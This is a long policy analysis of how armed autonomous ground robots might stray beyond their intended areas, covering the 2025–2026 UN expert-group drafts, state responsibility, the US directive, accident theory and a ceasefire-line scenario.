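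Suppose a commander sends a robot with autonomous targeting to guard an empty field with a village just beyond its boundary. The commander's judgement that the robot won't hit civilians applies only to the field. If a poor position estimate gives the robot a 23% chance of crossing the boundary, as in the earlier example, a commander who knows this has not limited the weapon's effects to the field. At 0.13%, the case for using the robot is much stronger, though the law sets no threshold for acceptable risk.

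The legal test depends on what people could expect beforehand and does not require perfect prediction. Singapore's delegate made this point in the group's last session, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript that garbles some words. Under this test, a fault that nobody could have foreseen would not make deploying the robot unlawful, but ignoring a known fault might well do so. An army that often loses robots and never finds out why has a weak claim that it could anticipate what they would do.

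The duty also continues after launch. Norway cited the obligation of constant care in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of war victims. This obligation can require a fresh judgement when circumstances change, and Norway wanted the text to state that people must keep the ability to act on such judgements while the weapon operates. Singapore objected to similar wording from Ireland because an air-defence system may have only seconds to respond, too little time for anyone to intervene usefully. Finland added that every weapon has a point after which an attack can no longer be aborted. These objections are good ones for a missile interceptor but much weaker for a ground robot that may drive for three hours before it meets anybody.

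The draft's prohibition covers only effects in attack. A robot that leaves its area without firing at anyone doesn't violate it, but may break other rules, especially if it crosses a border.

### If the robot enters a neutral country

The armed forces of both sides in a war may not enter a neutral country's territory. A state is generally responsible for what its armed forces do, and under the December draft responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines". If one of its armed robots crossed into a neutral country, a government would find it hard to argue that its armed forces had not entered.

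A state whose robot strayed across a border could argue that the crossing was unintentional. International law excuses a state only in narrow circumstances, when an irresistible or unforeseen event makes it impossible to comply, and generally not if the state's own conduct brought the situation about. Ordinary navigation drift is foreseeable, so it would be a poor excuse if the army had sent the robot close to a border without satellite navigation. Spoofing is a better excuse, because the enemy used false satellite signals to steer the robot. Even then, an army that knew about the spoofing would have to explain why it relied on those signals. It is uncertain how a court would divide the blame between the two armies.

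Retrieving the robot is also difficult. Its owners would need the neutral government's permission to send soldiers across the border, because entering without it would be a second violation. They could instead ask that government to make the robot safe, but the government's bomb-disposal team might need codes that the owners would rather keep secret.

Delegates disagreed about which law the text should cite, a question that bears on such cases. Israel wanted to require compliance with IHL alone. Pakistan objected that targeting rules don't cover questions such as state responsibility, and Ukraine also wanted a broader reference to international law. The United States suggested "rules of international law applicable in armed conflict", which Australia thought would include state responsibility. A state is responsible for its robots whether or not this text mentions it. But a robot sitting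 idle in a field in a neutral country breaks no targeting rule, so a text confined to IHL would do little for that country.

### The December 2025 draft, clause by clause

The draft lists five measures that states "should" use to ensure human judgement and control, which makes them recommendations. The surrounding clauses are firmer, stating that some uses are "prohibited" and that autonomous weapons "may only be used" in accordance with IHL. The list also begins with "inter alia" ("among other things"), so a state could choose other measures and leave one of these out. Another clause obliges states to take the measures into account when they design, develop and use the weapons, so they would have to consider a perimeter but could decide against it.

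The first measure concerns the chain of command. The other four bear directly on straying.

One requirement in the draft is that those responsible for the weapon can anticipate and control its effects, including by limiting its targets, duration, geographical scope and number of engagements. The draft gives no figures for these limits. A limit of 2,000 square km would satisfy the wording but would not restrict the Droid machine-gun robot, because its battery already confines it to a slightly smaller area.

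Another limit is that the system cannot "significantly" modify its mission parameters without human intervention, for example through machine learning while it operates. This should prevent a robot from redrawing its own boundary. But the draft doesn't define "significantly", and a 300 m detour around a crater may be trivial in open country and serious next to a village. The clause also doesn't cover some of the most likely causes of straying, such as a drifting position estimate or a crew loading last week's boundary, because in those cases the robot hasn't modified its mission parameters.

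The measure on stopping the weapon is that it can be "deactivated in a timely manner and/or incorporate" mechanisms for self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation. The "and/or" permits three designs:

- A robot with only a remote off switch. If the enemy jams the link, nobody can switch it off.
- A robot with only a built-in mechanism, such as a timer. An operator who sees it approaching a village with six hours left on the timer can do nothing.
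- A robot with both.

The draft accepts all three designs equally, though their failure rates can differ greatly. If jamming defeats the remote switch one time in ten and the timer independently fails one time in a hundred, a robot with both stays active after its time limit one time in a thousand. The mine protocol requires two mechanisms for some mines and caps their failure rate. The draft sets no such cap, doesn't define "timely", and doesn't require any of the three designs to be able to bring the robot home.

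The last measure is to limit the weapon's operation to a "defined perimeter" and its use to military objects. This is the draft's most direct limit on straying, because "operation" arguably includes driving as well as shooting. However, a line on the commander's map would satisfy the wording even if the robot had no geofence to enforce it. The clause also does not specify how accurately the robot must know its position or what it must do if it leaves the perimeter.

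The rest of the draft also pays little attention to navigation. Under the draft, states should review a modification that significantly affects how the weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or its anticipated effects. A unit that installed new route-following software might conclude that it needed no review. States must also investigate incidents that may involve violations of IHL, but this would not cover a robot that got lost for a day and hurt nobody. Engineers would learn the most about straying from such incidents, before somebody gets killed.

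As noted earlier, none of these clauses covers a robot that drives itself but needs an operator's permission to fire.

### What survived until September 2026

The perimeter clause was the first to be removed. The July 2026 draft that the ICRC commented on had four measures of control instead of five, and the ICRC complained that the restriction on targets, which had been in the same clause as the perimeter, was missing. In the final week, delegates debated four measures: the chain of command, limits on effects, mission parameters and deactivation. The limits on effects still included geographical scope, but there was no longer a separate requirement for a perimeter.

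The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, had also proposed removing the limit on the number of engagements. Norway and Nigeria wanted it restored. Norway argued that requiring fresh authorisation after a set number of engagements is a practical way to keep a weapon acting as people intended. The chair's wording allowed a substantial change to mission parameters if a human made or authorised it. Belgium pointed out that this human could be someone working for the manufacturer, and wanted the text to specify a person operating the system.

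The chair circulated a revised draft on 3 September. According to the United Nations transcript for that day, he had removed a paragraph telling states not to make or acquire autonomous weapons that cannot comply with international humanitarian law. Some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, and he thought "should" might weaken duties that states already have. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion.

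On 4 September, hours before the adoption, he put on record how the group understood its characterisation of an autonomous weapon. According to the United Nations transcript, he said it depends on what a system is capable of, not on its purpose or main function. A robot with an automatic firing mode, one of the doubtful cases mentioned earlier, therefore apparently counts even if its unit keeps the mode switched off. He also distinguished between a class of targets, such as tanks, and a specific group that personnel have picked out, such as a particular formation. A system that selects its own targets within a class still counts as autonomous. By implication, one sent against a specific formation may not, even though a robot on such a mission might follow its target out of the area.

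The delegations adopted the report that night and discussed it the following week at a preparatory meeting for the convention's Review Conference. The transcript of that meeting, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, contains the best clues to what happened in the last hours before adoption. Austria complained that the group had deleted important paragraphs and that a few delegations had made last-minute changes, some of them fundamental. Austria didn't name the paragraphs, but France listed limits on a system's ability to modify its mission parameters among the missing elements.

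That clause seems to have been removed very late. On the afternoon of 4 September, Türkiye was still recording its interpretation that the clause allowed autonomous functions within parameters a human had already authorised, "including for self-protection and navigation".

| Measure | December 2025 draft | Proposals in the final week | Evidence after adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration and area | Limits on targets, duration, area and number of engagements | The same, without the number of engagements | The chair confirmed that the report has measures of control, but didn't list them |
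| Mission parameters | No significant change by the system without human intervention | No substantial change unless a human makes or authorises it | France listed it as missing |
| Deactivation | Timely deactivation "and/or" a built-in mechanism | Timely deactivation or neutralisation; the US and China proposed looser wording | Unclear; not on France's list |
| Perimeter | Operation limited to a defined perimeter | No longer a separate measure | No sign that it returned |

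These statements don't show whether the deactivation clause survived. Its absence from France's list is weak evidence that it did, since France would probably have noticed the loss. But Panama regretted that the report lacked some measures on how to apply human judgement and control in practice, and deactivation could be one of them. The wording of the final report, which the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) lists as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, would settle whether the clause survived, and whether the limits on duration and area, which China had wanted to remove, did too.

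Even the clauses that remained in the report create no obligations. They are elements for a possible instrument, and Türkiye stated that they create no new legal duties.

### Why governments disagree

Much of the argument was about whether the measures are requirements or suggestions. The ICRC told the session that they were already a minimum, because they set no maximum area or time, they reflect what militaries do with existing weapons, and some require only that users *can* limit or deactivate the weapon. It said that weakening them further would make them meaningless. Israel wanted to introduce them with "can include, where appropriate", and Australia would not support wording that required them in all circumstances. Bangladesh warned that phrases like "can limit" would make the safeguards optional.

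The United States objects to "human control" as a legal standard. In 2025, it argued that "human judgment and control" was a new term that states interpret differently and international humanitarian law does not require, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. The United States proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to Varella (2026) in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*.

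Pakistan gave the best reply, arguing that care is a standard of conduct, while capacity is the ability to act. If care is enough, a diligent commander has met the obligation whatever the weapon can do. For example, an officer could carefully check the map, the boundary and the forecast, then launch a robot that nobody can stop, and still have met the obligation.

The American delegate opposed the wording "in a timely manner" for deactivation because IHL does not impose abstract time limits on weapons. The United States preferred measures "to the extent feasible" to deactivate a weapon once it no longer serves the military purpose for which it was activated. This wording comes from the mine protocol, and it suits a mine left over after a battle better than a robot that has strayed. If the robot has missed its turn on the way to a crossroads that still needs guarding, a commander could argue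 that it still serves its purpose.

The United States also wanted parts of the text to be stronger. It thought "can limit" was too weak, since people have to limit a weapon's effects where the law requires it. It also proposed a new measure on redirecting, suspending or cancelling an engagement and on monitoring and intervening in the weapon's operation, again to the extent feasible. This measure is closer to a duty to keep a robot recallable than anything in the December draft.

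China wanted to keep the limit on types of targets but drop those on scale, duration and area, because armies can meet their legal duties in different ways in different battles. Its version of the deactivation clause would have had developers build in deactivation capabilities "as needed". It pointed out that some small weapons deactivate automatically when they lose their connection. That is a good way to handle a lost connection, but "as needed" would let a developer decide that a robot doesn't need the capability.

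Russia sees no convincing argument for any new restrictions. It accepts that human control is important, but wants each state to choose its own methods of control, and it expects autonomous weapons to reduce some of the harm of war. Ukraine, whose army reports tens of thousands of robot missions a month, supported the list of measures. It said they had parallels going back to the Hague Conventions of 1907, which include the one-hour rule for drifting mines.

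### What the ICRC would add

The ICRC considers the draft good enough to start negotiations but wants two additions. The first is a ban on autonomous weapons that people trigger by their presence or whose target profile represents people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not risk serious violations, because a wounded or surrendering soldier is no longer a lawful target. It also worries that police forces, armed groups and criminals would get hold of them.

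The second would restrict autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, radars and warships. A tank remains a military object wherever it is, but some other objects are military targets only temporarily, such as the second's example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while. A weapon with the bus on its target list may strike after the bus has gone back to carrying civilians.

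The second proposal would help a lot when a robot strays, though neither proposal is about straying. A limit on targets still works if the robot is wrong about its position, whereas a limit on area fails. If a robot that can attack only tanks ends up in a village, the villagers are much safer than if it can attack anyone carrying something long and thin. They could still be harmed if its software mistakes a tractor for a tank, or if they are near a real tank when the robot attacks it.

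The ban would limit armies considerably. A machine gun is mostly a weapon against people, so the ban would rule out the self-driving, self-firing robot that DevDroid has in mind, though not today's remotely fired guns. Armies that want robots to replace infantry are likely to resist such a ban, and the group's report doesn't include one.

### Two more years of talks

Stop Killer Robots (2026), which campaigns for a treaty, reports that by August 2026 more than 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text. Of these, 66 were parties to the CCW, just over half of the total, but any one party can block a decision.

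At the preparatory meeting in September, Austria argued that more discussion without a mandate to negotiate would settle nothing, and that without common rules each country would interpret the law in its own way. South Africa wanted a clear negotiating mandate after more than a decade of talks. Switzerland also wanted a binding instrument, but was open to combining it with purely political commitments.

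The United States wanted a multi-year mandate with more meetings each year, smaller groups on legal and technical questions, and voluntary exchanges about what states do in practice. Russia preferred to continue discussions in the existing group. India would support more deliberation and did not want rules that stigmatise new technology. Türkiye had already insisted that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument.

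The Review Conference in November 2026 produced a compromise. Anews, a Turkish news outlet, reports that the group of experts now has two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible. The UN Secretary-General had wanted states to conclude one by the end of 2026.

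The ICRC regretted the lack of an immediate mandate to negotiate a binding agreement. It urged states to act on a resolution that a committee of the UN General Assembly had approved the month before, in which 163 states called for negotiations. Votes in the General Assembly don't need consensus, which helps explain why the result in Geneva was so cautious despite this large majority.

The new mandate runs until late 2028. If it leads to a protocol, that protocol will bind only the governments that join it.

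### The American directive

For now, the most specific limits are the ones governments set for their own forces. The best known is the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, last updated in 2023. Under the directive, a weapon that can't complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended must end the engagement or get further input from an operator.

This rule is stronger than the December draft in some ways. It is mandatory for the department's own weapons, and it specifies what must happen when a weapon can't stay within the limit. It also ties the limit to the commander's intent, so a robot that follows an outdated boundary file violates the limit even though its software reports no error. But the robot can't detect the violation, so it won't end the engagement.

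The directive also lets the commander decide the size of the limit, which may be a very large area or a very long mission. This is consistent with the American position in Geneva, where the United States objected to time limits imposed in the abstract. The rule also applies only when a robot engages targets, not when it is driving.

The department can rewrite the directive without any other state's consent. Private agreements may also come to depend on it. Varella quotes the alleged wording of a 2026 contract between OpenAI and the department, under which the company's AI will not independently direct autonomous weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". American diplomats maintain that international humanitarian law does not require human control. On their reading, how much the contract forbids depends on domestic law, regulations and the department's own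 policy.

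## Would the limits hold in a long war?

An army could send out its first robot that can fire on its own with a written rule on time and area, a geofence, a lost-link timer and a separate cut-off. In a long war, each of these limits would have thousands of chances to fail, and commanders would have many reasons to relax them. As far as the public knows, nobody has yet fought for years with such robots, so both sides of the argument rely on evidence about what armies want, how other weapons have performed and why organisations have accidents.

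### Why an army might keep its limits

Soldiers don't want a weapon nearby that might shoot them, and this fear has restrained armies before. Kevin Fahey said that everybody lost confidence in the SWORDS robot after its turret moved without a command. Many American officers reportedly said they would never scatter mines with timers in their own area of operations, and their reluctance didn't come from a treaty. In Scientific American's *Robotics Prof Sees Threat in Military Robots*, an article from about 2008, the missile specialist Dennis Gormley says that worries about robots running amok ignore how militaries make decisions. He adds that air force officials tend to be slow to adopt technology that might make their pilots look obsolete.

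But an army's fear of its own robots mainly gives it a reason to stop them from turning back towards its own lines. It has less reason to stop them from advancing too far, which endangers enemy soldiers and civilians. Gormley's stalling officials also had enough pilots to protect, while Ukraine is short of soldiers. News Anyway's *Ukraine Ground Robots Build Operational Endurance as Mission Count Surges* (2026) quotes a robot-unit commander who says that Ukraine's army could not exist now without the work the robots do. *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine’s front line* (Noone, 2026) quotes the announcement of a Ukrainian design competition whose key objective is to "maximise the automation of the front lines".

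Some people who use the robots want to keep control of them. Grek, a robot-company commander in Ukraine's Kraken regiment, told reporters that "keeping humans involved in decision-making remains essential". He is probably sincere, but people still control most robots remotely, so we can't infer from his remark what his regiment would accept if the enemy cut the control links for a month.

Armies will probably keep a scarce robot like the Uran-9 recallable because they want it back, and the US Department of Defense's engineering advice, with its recovery points and reserves of energy, is based on the same expectation. But a unit that expects to lose most of its robots has little reason to look for one that has vanished, and in Ukraine both sides lose ground robots in large numbers. *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that claim and a lower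 count from Ukraine's General Staff, 3,213 since 2022. The two figures may count different things, such as robots hit and robots destroyed, but both are large. When Russian drones stopped an assault by 28 armed Ukrainian robots, Axe commented that it wouldn't matter much, because Ukraine was building them by the tens of thousands.

Armies can also test robots before using them, far more easily than they can test mines. The trouble is the number of tests. To show with 95% confidence that a robot strays less than once in 10,000 missions, engineers need about 30,000 trials without a failure. According to BGR's *Ukrainian Troops Are Getting Tons Of War Robots*, Ukraine has about 550 models from 270 manufacturers. Testing each one separately would take

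$$550 \times 30{,}000 = 16.5 \text{ million trials},$$

almost a hundred times the 171,000 missions that Ukraine counted in the first ten months of 2026. Simulation could cover some of these, but only for conditions that somebody thought to simulate. A new software version could require many of the trials again.

### How much harm before someone intervenes?

Testing reduces how often a robot fails, but Scharre is at least as concerned with what happens after a failure. He defines a weapon's damage potential as the harm it could do from when it starts to fail until a person can correct it. This depends on how dangerous the weapon is, how fast it attacks, how much ammunition it carries, how far it can reach and how long people take to notice and act.

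He compares two weapons that attack radars from the air. An American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that somebody has chosen. An Israeli Harpy drone searches a wide area for more than two and a half hours and picks a radar itself. If both had the same faulty sensor, the Harpy would be more likely to hit the wrong target because it searches for longer and over a wider area. A reusable drone with several missiles would be worse, since it could repeat the mistake until it ran out of missiles.

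The same reasoning applies to an armed ground robot. Suppose its faulty software classifies everyone it detects as an enemy, and the robot carries 300 rounds, like the Droid, and fires about 500 a minute. The reaction times in this table are illustrative.

| Who can intervene | Rounds fired before the error stops |
|---|---|
| An operator approves each 10-round burst and refuses the second | 10 |
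| An operator watches and stops the gun after 10 seconds | About 83 |
| Nobody | Up to 300, or 36 seconds of continuous fire |

The software is equally bad in all three rows. An operator who approves each burst may still approve a wrong one, but can then stop approving more.

Supervision does little good if people can't act in time. Hilliker recounts a South African exercise in 2007 in which an automated anti-aircraft gun began firing wildly, which he attributes to a software glitch. It fired until its 500-round magazine was empty, killing nine people and wounding 14. Some of the dead were operators trying to shut it down. People could at least reach that gun. Scharre points out that today's human-supervised autonomous weapons are on ships, bases and vehicles where people are present and can disable them by hand. Operators could not do this with a robot several kilometres away.

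Scharre's other main concern is that a whole fleet could fail in the same way. Thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to all make the same mistake, but robots running identical software might. Commanders therefore need to consider how much damage all the robots of one type could do together, even if each is more reliable than a soldier.

Ukraine's use of 550 models gives some protection against robots failing together, since a fault in one model may be absent from another. But different models can share parts. DevDroid's gun module is already mounted on another firm's chassis, and one company's driving software could run on dozens of models. The protection may also be temporary if the models are standardized. Ivan Halenko, a Ukrainian officer quoted by BGR, complains that the robots have different motors, connectors, and even nuts and bolts. Standard models would be easier to repair and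 test, but they would also be more likely to fail together.

### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow gave a more general reason to expect failures in *Normal Accidents* (1984), a book written partly in response to the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant. According to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), he predicted catastrophic failures in hazardous systems whose interactions are "complex and tightly coupled". Interactions are complex when parts affect one another in ways nobody planned, and tightly coupled when one failure leads to the next before people can work out what is happening.

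Scharre retells the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Moisture from a leaky seal got into an unrelated system, which shut off two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but somebody had left a valve closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have warned the operators. The reactor shut itself down but was still hot. A relief valve opened to release the pressure and then stuck open, and its indicator light failed. All this took 13 seconds. The operators took eight minutes to discover the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to discover the open one. Each fault was minor and preventable, but nobody had foreseen the combination.

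A moving ground robot is only loosely coupled. At 7 km/h it takes more than eight minutes to drive a kilometre, so an operator with a working link has time to think. But its gun can fire all its ammunition in 36 seconds, which leaves much less time. Scharre compares the person who approves each attack to a stock market circuit breaker, which halts trading before one bad sale sets off the next. Removing that person makes the system more tightly coupled, even if nothing else changes.

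Safeguards can also fail together. The Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan had backup generators in case it lost power and walls in case of flooding. In 2011 one earthquake cut the power and sent a wave over the walls that disabled 12 of the 13 generators. Jamming could likewise block a robot's satellite navigation, its operator's stop order and its position reports all at once. Multiplying the failure rates of these three safeguards, as if they were independent, would make the robot look much safer than it is.

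Military systems have had accidents of this kind. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery misidentified a British Tornado jet as a missile. The system that identifies friendly aircraft should have caught the mistake but performed badly, as it had in many training exercises. The operator trusted the machine and approved the shot, which killed the crew. Nine days later, another Patriot detected a missile that didn't exist, probably because of electromagnetic interference. The operator brought the battery to "ready", apparently not realising that it was set to fire automatically, and it shot down an American F-18, killing the pilot.

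The Patriot batteries stayed where the army had put them, so they show how control of a weapon can fail but not how a robot might stray. They weaken the argument that fear of hitting friendly troops keeps weapons safe, because the army knew about the identification problem and hadn't fixed it. In the first case, a human had approved the shot. Still, people stopped the batteries before many more aircraft were shot down.

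Perrow's theory is limited as a guide to policy because it doesn't predict how often accidents will happen. "Inevitable over a long enough time" could mean one a week or one a century. Scharre himself says designers often can't predict the rate. For example, after the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, the physicist Richard Feynman found that estimates at NASA of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from 1 in 100 among engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers.

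### Organisations that rarely have accidents

Some organisations run dangerous technology for years with very few accidents. Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and colleagues studied how nuclear power plants, aircraft carriers and the electrical grid do this, and called them high-reliability organisations. Their members expect failure, learn from near misses and practise improvising so that they can cope with events the manual doesn't cover. *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018), which describes this research, argues that when AI does high-risk work, the people and the software together need to function as a high-reliability organisation.

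According to *ARCHES*, Perrow attributed some disasters to serious managerial failures rather than to the technology itself, and saw these failures as a different kind of problem from the one he had described. If robots stray mostly for managerial reasons, such as a boundary file that is a week out of date, better management could prevent most of the straying.

Scharre's most impressive military example is SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme. Between 1915 and 1963 the navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, about one every three years. It then began checking design, materials, construction and testing under SUBSAFE, and by 2003 it had never lost a certified submarine. That is strong evidence that a military can make a dangerous machine much safer. But Scharre doubts that SUBSAFE would work for autonomous weapons in general, and thinks that applying its standards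 across many military communities and countries would be "effectively impossible".

Ukraine's robot units seem unlikely to report near misses, because many are new and they earn points for successful missions but not for such reports. Awarding points for the reports would be easy, though some units might invent near misses to earn them.

Good habits can also fade. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) combines the two theories using a third, disaster incubation theory, in which an organisation's reliability slowly declines until an unlikely event causes an accident. It calls the slow departure from safe procedure practical drift. For example, a crew might skip the second check of the boundary file one night while under fire. If nothing bad happens, the crew skips it again the next night, and the check seems more pointless the longer this goes well.

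The paper also describes how organisations can resist such drift by letting operators decide quickly for themselves while everyone shares the same safety goals. That seems feasible for a settled crew, but a battalion that keeps losing experienced people would have to teach those goals repeatedly.

### What one in 10,000 means for a fleet

A failure rate that sounds tiny can still produce regular failures if the fleet is large. The following example is illustrative, since nobody has published a rate of straying. Suppose that one mission in 10,000 ends with a robot outside its intended area, and that the army runs 31,398 missions a month, the number Ukraine counted in October 2026. The expected number of cases is

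$$31{,}398 \times \frac{1}{10{,}000} \approx 3.1$$

a month. If the missions are independent, the chance of at least one is

$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{31{,}398} \approx 96\%.$$

Over a year at that pace, the army should expect about 38.

Very few of these would involve a gun, because the October figure covers logistics and evacuation missions. If armed robots carried out 2% as many missions, or 628 a month, the chance of at least one straying would be about 6% in any month and 53% over a year. The official count probably leaves out failed missions, so the true number of trips may be higher.

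The weakest assumption is that missions stray independently of one another. Suppose instead that a bad update has a 1% chance of reaching the whole fleet each month, and that it makes 1% of that month's missions stray. If nothing else ever went wrong, the long-run average would be the same, one in 10,000.

| | Independent faults | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of strays a month | 3.1 | 3.1 |
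| Chance of any in a given month | 96% | 1% |
| Number in a month when it happens | Usually 1 to 6 | About 314 |
| Chance of two years without one | Practically nil | 79% |

An army with the left-hand fleet would learn about the fleet's problem in the first month. The right-hand fleet would probably have a perfect record for two years, and its commanders would probably conclude that the limits were stricter than necessary.

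A shared fault is easier to contain, though, if somebody spots it quickly. The fleet in the example runs about 1,000 missions a day, so the bad update would cause about ten strays on the first day. An army that halted every affected robot that evening would avoid the other 300. The US Navy grounded its Fire Scouts after one went off course, but it could do without a test helicopter for a few weeks. News Anyway reports that Ukraine's defence minister wants robots to handle all front-line logistics. Once they do, halting them for a day would leave soldiers without ammunition or water, and a commander might reasonably prefer to lose ten robots.

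### Jamming and the pressure to loosen limits

Jamming is the most direct pressure to loosen the limits, because it cuts robots off from the operators they depend on. The "Lava" regiment values its self-driving supply robot partly because it can keep working without a link. An armed robot with the same ability would keep fighting after losing its link, with nobody able to stop it.

Scharre distinguishes three settings for a weapon that loses contact. A fail-safe weapon attacks only targets a person has already approved. A fail-dangerous one may also shoot back in self-defence, and a fail-deadly one may attack new targets it finds. A unit that keeps losing fail-safe robots whenever the enemy turns on a jammer will want to switch to fail-dangerous. Scharre thinks limited self-defence might be justified for some uncrewed vehicles. Self-defence is riskier for a ground robot near a village, where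 a soldier coming to capture it and a farmer coming to look at it may behave much the same. For unattended vehicles that people might tamper with, he prefers non-lethal measures.

Armies can respond to jamming without giving up control. Ryan reports that Ukraine's Third Army Corps set up radio beacons on the ground to keep its drones flying through heavy GPS jamming. Approving a shot also requires much less data than steering by video, perhaps a single image and a yes or no. Scharre suggests putting the operator in a nearby vehicle with a short-range link that is hard to jam. He also doubts that letting weapons choose human targets by themselves has much military use, because people on foot move slowly enough for an operator to approve each shot.

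These are good arguments for keeping a person involved, but moving the operator closer puts a soldier back within reach of enemy drones, which armies buy robots to avoid. Lost-link timers create similar pressure to loosen the limits, because a shorter timer reduces how far a robot travels after losing contact but causes more false alarms.

### Boundaries that units can widen

Somebody in the unit can usually change a robot's geofence, and they will often have a sensible reason to. According to Noone, five Russian soldiers slipped behind Ukrainian lines near Dobropillya and hid in a few buildings. Operators killed them with three aerial drones and two ground robots carrying machine guns. If a geofence had kept those robots out of the Ukrainian rear, their unit would have had to widen it or send infantry. But the rear is where a robot that fires on its own would be most likely to meet friendly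 troops and civilians.

Small changes to a limit add up. If crews lengthened a 10-minute timer by 10% every month, it would reach about 31 minutes after a year, although nobody had decided to triple it. Each new crew would treat the setting it inherited as normal.

Designers could probably slow this drift considerably by storing an outer boundary where the crew can't change it, requiring a senior officer's key for any extension, and making extensions expire after a day. However, News Anyway reports that Ukrainian units can order equipment directly from domestic manufacturers through a digital system. A manufacturer that locked its settings might lose orders to one that didn't, unless the defence ministry required all manufacturers to do so.

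Whether the limits hold also depends on the kind of war. Scharre writes that states fighting for survival may logically accept bigger risks. Hilliker similarly distinguishes total war, where commanders would accept a robot's mistakes as collateral damage, from counterinsurgency, where one such mistake could turn the population against them. So limits are most likely to hold when an army needs the goodwill of the people living near its robots, and least likely when a country expects to lose without the robots. A long war can move an army from one situation to the other.

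### Can anyone outside check?

States would find it easier to keep strict limits if they could see their enemies doing the same, but most of these limits are invisible from outside. A robot that waits for an operator's permission and one that fires by itself may differ only in a software setting. Inspectors could read the software, but the army could install another version the next day. Even after an attack, Anews notes that public information does not always establish how far humans were involved.

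According to research cited in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), a paper on automation in nuclear forces, an organisation's ability to judge risks and field reliable systems depends at least as much on its bureaucracy as on its technology. Even an inspector with all the code would not know whether operators consider each shot before approving it or approve it out of habit.

Physical limits are easier to check. An inspector can measure a battery, see whether a metal stop keeps the gun from turning past a certain angle, and test a separate cut-off. An army could also give a neutral body a cryptographic fingerprint of its software, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program but doesn't reveal what the program does. If a robot later caused an incident and investigators got hold of it, they could compare its software with the fingerprint. The army could still load different software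 in the meantime, but the change would be easier to detect.

The limits may also stop applying when a robot changes hands. Noel Sharkey, a robotics professor, warned in Scientific American that the technology could reach the wrong people, citing reports that Hezbollah had flown drones across the Israeli border in 2004 and 2006. Gormley replied that turning a build-it-yourself aeroplane into a drone bomb would take years and was beyond any terrorist group. His 2008 argument about aircraft applies poorly to ground robots in 2026, when Ukrainian soldiers fit weapons to supply robots themselves. According to Anews, the UN human rights office has warned that autonomous weapons that target people could become easier for armed groups and criminals to get unless states ban them.

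Buyers would still need batteries, spare parts and ammunition, which a seller can withhold. A seller can also design the software to stop working unless it is renewed regularly. A good workshop could bypass that lock, as it could on a captured robot, so these measures would delay misuse more than prevent it.

### The first hour after a robot crosses a ceasefire line

Suppose a ceasefire line separates a northern army from a southern one. The southern army has a robot with autonomous targeting at a crossroads 500 m south of the line. At 02:00 the robot loses its link and starts driving north at 7 km/h. It crosses the line just after 02:04.

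If the southern army has kept strict limits, the geofence should stop the robot before the line. If the geofence fails because the position estimate is wrong, a five-minute lost-link timer disarms the gun at 02:05, when the robot is about 80 m past the line. A northern patrol then finds an armed vehicle that can't shoot. This still violates the ceasefire, but two officers can probably settle it by telephone.

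Suppose the crew has lengthened the timer to 30 minutes because of false alarms. The gun stays live until 02:30, when the robot could be 3 km inside northern territory. At 02:10 it meets the patrol and kills two soldiers.

At that point the southern crew knows only that the link has failed, which happens often, and may not have told anyone. The northern survivors know that a machine gun is firing at them, but in the dark they may not realise that it is mounted on a robot. Even if they do, they can't tell whether somebody is steering the robot, whether it chose its targets, or whether a southern commander ordered the attack.

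The northern army can soon prove that a southern robot fired on its side of the line, since it will have the bodies, drone video and perhaps the robot, but it can't prove intent. The southern army has a record of the lost link, but the northern army has no reason to trust a file its enemy could have edited. If somebody had fed the robot false satellite signals, the record might even show it standing at its crossroads. The southern army might also suspect a trick. Hilliker describes a fictional scenario in which insurgents provoke a robot into shooting and send a volunteer into its line of fire. An investigation eventually exposes the plot, but by then the uproar has sidelined every robot.

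The obvious step is to call the other side. Scharre discusses a similar problem in 1983, when a Soviet warning system falsely reported American missiles. Soviet officers could have asked Washington over the hotline whether it had launched them, but Washington would have denied it even if it had, so they would have learned little from a denial. Suppose the northern commander thinks an accident and an attack are equally likely. If the southern army would deny an attack in either case, he should still put the chance of an attack at 50% after hearing its denial.

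An action that would be costly for a real attacker is better evidence. The southern army could halt all its other robots near the line and let northern drones watch. If it would do this 80% of the time after an accident but only 10% of the time during an attack, the chance that it was an accident becomes

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.1} \approx 89\%.$$

The percentages are invented, but they show why an offer to let the northern army destroy the stray robot would be less convincing. An attacker could easily accept losing one robot. The southern army should still make the offer, because sending its own drone to destroy the robot would mean crossing the line a second time.

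The northern commander has more time than the Soviet officers had, since one machine gun doesn't threaten his country. He can pull the patrol back, destroy the robot and wait for an explanation. But if 20 robots received the same faulty boundary file and crossed at once, it would look to him like a planned offensive, and he would have much less reason to wait. The southern commander would therefore have to halt every robot with that file before anyone knew what had gone wrong, and leave their crossroads unguarded while the northern army decided how to respond.
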